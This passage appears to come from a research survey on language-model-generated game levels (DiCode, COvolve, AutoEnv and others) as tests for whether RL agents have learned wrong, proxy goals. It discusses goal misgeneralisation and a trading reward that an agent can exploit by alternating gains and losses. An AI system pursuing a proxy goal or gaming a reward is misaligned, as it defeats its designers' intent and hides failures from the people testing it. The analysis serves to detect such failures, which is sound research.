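where R is its latest average return in the original game and d is a fixed minimum. The researchers added the bonus because the agent would otherwise collect easy rewards and ignore the goal. A low success rate then did not show whether the level was too hard or the agent was not trying to complete it. Testers face a similar problem when they try to distinguish a capability failure from a wrong goal, although this agent was simply following its reward.

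The bonus helps with training, but it changes the original reward rule in the generated levels. A tester could remove the bonus and score the agent by the game's own rewards. The agent's input also includes a list of the level's target achievements, so the tester would have to supply the same list as in the original game.

DiCode derives new levels from an existing level only if the agent solves that level at least half the time and solves each level already derived from it less than a quarter of the time. Among qualifying levels, it favours those with high learnability. Suppose the model changes one feature of a mastered level and the agent's success rate falls from 90 per cent to zero. DiCode would rarely replay the new level and would soon try a different change to the old one. But a tester would want to investigate why a small change caused such a large drop. DiCode's archive records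 success rates and which level came from which, so a tester could search it for such pairs. In many of them the new level would just be harder, but the list would be much shorter than the whole archive.

The prompt calls for small steps towards harder parts of the game and discourages "sideways" robustness unless it clearly helps the agent progress. However, it suggests changing the layout when the agent does well in a generated level but badly in the original game. This suggestion would not apply to an agent whose proxy goal works in both.

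The held-out test has the same limitation, because its 1,024 new worlds came from the original game's generator and repeat any correlation it contains. DiCode's agents had an average return of 48.55 in these worlds, compared with 41.59 for the best alternative. The agents also spent a fifth of their training in the original game, which could correct a proxy goal that works only in the generated levels, but not one that works in both.

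In two further experiments, the levels were less useful when the model had less control or information. When the model could choose a level's goal but not change its world, the average return fell to 42.82. When the model had no information about earlier levels or the agent's performance, the return fell to 41.12, about the same as with no generated levels.

### Earlier and narrower systems

*EnvGen* (2024) applied a similar idea to Crafter and to Heist, a Procgen game in which the agent opens locks to steal a gem. According to the DiCode paper, EnvGen's language model fills in a structured settings file instead of writing a program. It can therefore vary only what a person has made adjustable. In Crafter, the agent practised in generated versions of the game over four cycles, but only its achievements in the original game counted towards its score. The researchers reasonably explained that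 scores from the original and generated versions are not directly comparable. As a result, the published scores do not measure how the agent behaved when the game changed.

*Eurekaverse* (2024) uses a language model to write code for terrain on which robots practise. According to the DiCode paper, *Eurekaverse* aims to improve movement skills and physical robustness. New terrain would reveal that a robot had learned the wrong goal only if it changed which route or destination the robot should choose.

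The model in *From Trainee to Trainer* has even less freedom. For each map size, it sets three numbers: the share of training tasks of that size, the share of squares that are holes, and the share of tasks in which one character must wait for another. The held-out test has three to five characters instead of the two in training, which mainly makes planning harder. An experiment that varies only such numbers gives little evidence about whether a model would propose moving the goal.

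### The same game without a language model

In *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of Craftax agent on levels that a rule-based program creates. The program lists the possible achievements and saves the agent's equipment and progress as starting points for further practice. It makes levels harder when the agent succeeds often.

| Training levels | Average return |
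|---|---|
| Original game only | 41.91 |
| Rule-based program | 46.70 |
| DiCode, model with 80 billion parameters | 45.88 |
| DiCode, model with 235 billion parameters | 48.55 |

The rule-based program improved the return by 4.8 points over ordinary training, about 70 per cent of the gain the DiCode paper reports for its largest model. The comparison is indirect because Zhu and colleagues quote DiCode's published scores instead of rerunning it. They also wrote detailed knowledge of the game into their program, including its recipes and which achievements must come before others.

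A good Craftax curriculum therefore doesn't require a language model if someone supplies this knowledge. Looking for wrong goals requires different knowledge, such as which features of the world happen to coincide with iron in every training level. A list of recipes shows that the player needs iron for a sword, but it doesn't show these coincidences. A language model could still be useful for suggesting such features, though neither paper used one for this.

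Zhu and colleagues also found that agents with similar average returns can behave very differently. They tested DiCode using a smaller language model, with and without extra rules for choosing levels. Over the last part of training, the two versions' average returns were almost identical, at 43.9 and 44.0. But the agents trained without the extra rules defeated a gnome warrior in 15.1 per cent of episodes, compared with 1.6 per cent for those trained with them.

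### COvolve: levels that defeat the current policies

In COvolve, a language model writes both the environments and the policies as programs. The experiments cover mazes with keys and locked doors, a flat space with obstacles, and city driving in the simulator CARLA. In each round, the model writes several altered versions of the latest environment. COvolve runs its existing policies in all of them and keeps the version with the lowest average success rate. The average gives each policy πᵢ a weight pᵢ, chosen to make the worst result across the earlier environments as good as possible:

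max_p min_θ Σᵢ pᵢ U(πᵢ; θ)

U is a policy's success rate in environment θ. A mixture of policies works better than the newest policy alone when the newest one fails in environments that older ones could solve.

Searching for the lowest return filled the stores of Abdel Sadek and colleagues with mazes in which the cheese was unreachable. COvolve avoids this by requiring its environments to pass solvability checks. If some policy can solve every candidate with certainty, the best possible success rate is always 1, and

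regret = 1 − success rate

The candidate with the lowest success rate then also has the highest regret. On a level that exposes an agent that always heads for the wrong place, the agent would have a regret of 1, so COvolve's rule would favour that level. The same level would have zero learnability in DiCode. COvolve's rule is clearly better for finding wrong goals, as long as the solvability checks are right.

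The prompts are less suitable. In the mazes, the model may add walls and up to six doors, and it must vary the layout between episodes. In the flat space, it may add new difficulties if the agent's task stays the same, but the prompt forbids "irrelevant randomness". This could rule out changes that don't affect the task but could affect the agent's behavior, like the red line that Langosco and colleagues put in their maze. The driving prompt is more useful because it allows exactly one structural change at a time, so if the policy behaves differently, a tester knows what to examine. In one generated street, the model put a red car beside the policy's own car to confuse the policy. This shows the model can add distractors, though its task was to find driving failures of any kind.

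COvolve's policies also differ from trained networks in that the language model writes them for a stated task, so they do not have to learn the goal from rewards. A program that looks up the position of the goal tile will go to a corner instead only if the model made a mistake in writing it. The researchers trained some ordinary reinforcement-learning agents in the mazes and the flat space, but most had a success rate near zero in the harder environments. Those environments would be poor tests of the goals of agents that fail this often, because such agents lack the skill to pursue any goal there.

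The researchers tested the policies on three standard mazes and a CARLA town that were not used in the search. The mixture of policies succeeded every time in the mazes and 71 per cent of the time in the town, compared with 62 per cent in the town for the newest policy alone. The mazes were much simpler than the generated ones and kept the same kind of task, so they tested whether the policies could handle new layouts, not whether they followed a misleading cue.

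### AutoEnv: inverted meanings and easier environments

AutoEnv's language model writes a complete environment from a theme, such as a dream world with coloured doors. It divides the code into three layers. One contains the rules and rewards, another determines what information the agent receives, and the last turns this information into text or an image.

A tester could use AutoEnv's layers to change one thing at a time. In CoinRun, for example, recolouring the coin would affect only the display, while making the end wall permeable would change the rules of movement. Moving the coin would require changing the program that generates the levels, which AutoEnv also writes for each environment. But Zhang and colleagues mostly used the layers to build different environments rather than variations of one.

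Eight of the 36 final environments have inverted meanings, so that poison, for example, might restore health and water reduce it. Seven language models earned on average 40.7 per cent of the estimated maximum reward in the inverted environments and 34.9 per cent in the others. The researchers had expected the inverted environments to be harder for language models, which have read a great deal about ordinary poison.

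Higher scores in the inverted environments do not show that inversion helped. These environments had their own themes, rules and levels and were not copies of ordinary ones with the meanings reversed. The researchers concluded that they were probably simpler. The published scores for each environment also suggest that the difference had little to do with meaning. One of the eight inverted environments was a pattern-matching task on which six of the seven models scored about 90 per cent. Without it, the average for the inverted environments falls to 35.2 per cent, almost the same as for the ordinary ones.

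Zhang and colleagues then tried to separate the effect of meaning from that of difficulty. In three ordinary environments, they inverted only the display and kept the rules and rewards the same. The table shows the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model they tested.

| Environment | What they inverted | Original score | Score after inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a weak point in a field | Displayed field strengths | 40.0% | 26.7% |
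| Finding treasure in a grid | Symbols for walls and open squares | 53.3% | 0% |
| Completing a picture | Displayed colour values | 32.4% | 8.6% |

The average drop was 68.8 per cent of the original score. This is much better evidence about inversion than the comparison between groups, and it suggests the opposite conclusion. The match is still imperfect, because the researchers describe the treasure grid as a simplified version, so inversion was not the only change. They also warned the model in the field task that meanings might be inverted.

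Of all the experiments with these systems, this one comes closest to changing a misleading cue while keeping the reward rule. The cue was the usual meaning of a symbol or number, which the model already knew. But a lower score does not show that the model had a wrong goal. In the treasure grid, Gemini worked out from its own movements that the symbols for walls and open squares were swapped. It still failed because it did not search the grid systematically, which looks like a lack of skill in exploration. In the picture task, it kept copying the displayed colours and did not work out the inversion despite repeated feedback. This could come from the misleading cue or from a failure to learn from feedback.

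The safest way to test an agent's goal is to use a pair of levels with the same rules, layout and prompt that differ only in the suspected cue. If a language model writes the second level from scratch, it may change the difficulty without anyone noticing, and an easier level could hide a wrong goal.

### Checking that generated code is usable as a test

A generated level is useful for testing goals only if its code runs, a competent agent can solve it, the reward rule is unchanged and the difficulty is about the same. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) finds that methods for checking correctness are well established, but that measuring diversity, complexity and realism has received less attention. The systems above also focus more on checking correctness than on measuring these other properties.

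DiCode tests each new level by having the agent take a few steps in it, and discards the level if the program fails to compile or crashes. About 60 per cent of programs pass. DiCode writes 12 programs for every 10 it needs and fills any gaps with old levels. It does not try to repair failed programs, because repair took more computing time than it saved. AutoEnv allows up to 40 rounds of repair, and 90 of its 100 environments passed the test for crashes. The two rates do not allow a fair comparison of the language models, because the programs and the number of attempts differ.

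**Solvability.** COvolve has the most direct checks that an environment can be solved. In the mazes, a search program looks for a route to the goal, accounting for locked doors and keys. If there is none, the generator tries another layout, up to 1,000 times. In the flat space, the check enlarges every obstacle by the agent's radius, so that a gap counts as open only if the agent fits through it. DiCode has no separate check, but it rarely selects an impossible level again because it favors levels with high learnability.

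A validator program may accept a level without checking that the agent can win it. Of the 90 AutoEnv environments that ran, 87 produced levels that their validators accepted. Zhang and colleagues publish the validator for one environment, a version of Connect Four. It checks that the board has the right size and a free column, that the game is not over and that at least one step remains, but not that the agent can still win. A script that plays the level successfully would be stronger evidence that the level is valid.

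The easiest way to protect the reward is to keep its code where the language model cannot change it. COvolve does this in the flat space, where a separate function decides whether the agent has reached the goal. If the model rewrites the whole program, a tester could record a few episodes, run them through the old and new reward functions, and check that the rewards match. The recordings should include the unusual events the variation is meant to produce, such as an agent running past a coin.

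*AutoControl Arena* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar separation to tests of language-model agents. Ordinary code keeps track of the facts that must stay consistent, while a language model writes the changing narrative around them. This reduces the risk that the simulated world contradicts itself. The system completes the whole process successfully more than 98 per cent of the time. In a test of goals, the reward and the positions of important objects would belong in the code.

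AutoEnv gives each environment a new reward rule. There is no original rule to preserve, so it matters whether the reward matches the description. In one environment, the agent trades goods and currencies and should make as much profit as possible. The reward function counts every gain but does not subtract later losses, so an agent can earn a high reward by alternating between gains and losses. GPT-5 scored 139 per cent of the estimated maximum, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a cautious estimate, not a bug. As with OMNI-EPIC's cube task, however, a tester who knew only the description could mistake the result for a proxy goal.

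**Difficulty.** AutoEnv's last check compares GPT-4o-mini with the stronger model DeepSeek-V3.1. If the weaker model consistently earns more reward, AutoEnv discards the environment on the assumption that its rewards are close to random. This removed 22 of the 87 remaining environments, leaving 65. The check makes sense for a benchmark of ability, but it could remove the most revealing environments from a test of goals. An agent that skilfully pursues a wrong goal can earn less than one that does almost nothing, as Shah and colleagues found with the coloured spheres.

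The success rate of a script that pursues the intended goal is a better measure of difficulty. If it falls from 95 per cent in the original level to 40 per cent in the variation, the variation is too hard to be informative. The HackAtari experiments used people instead of a script, but a script is more practical when there are thousands of levels.

Having people review the plans before the model writes any code also helps. In AutoEnv, a language model wrote all 100 themes, and a person reviewed 25 of them and asked for revisions, mostly to make vague rules explicit. Of the reviewed themes, 80 per cent passed every check, compared with 60 per cent of the others. The whole process averaged about $4 per environment, so a tester could afford to discard many failures.

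Checks can also be too strict. One of the extra rules that Zhu and colleagues studied allowed a level to target an achievement only after the agent had mastered everything that normally comes before it. The agents never entered the mines often enough to satisfy it, so 27 of the 67 achievements stayed off limits. Another rule rejected levels that started on a deep floor without the usual steps for getting there. In one run, none of the 25 levels about defeating a gnome warrior started on the warriors' floor or deeper before the researchers removed this rule, but 32 of 33 did afterwards. A tester should be careful with rules like these, because a level that reveals a wrong goal may well begin in a situation the agent would never reach in normal play.
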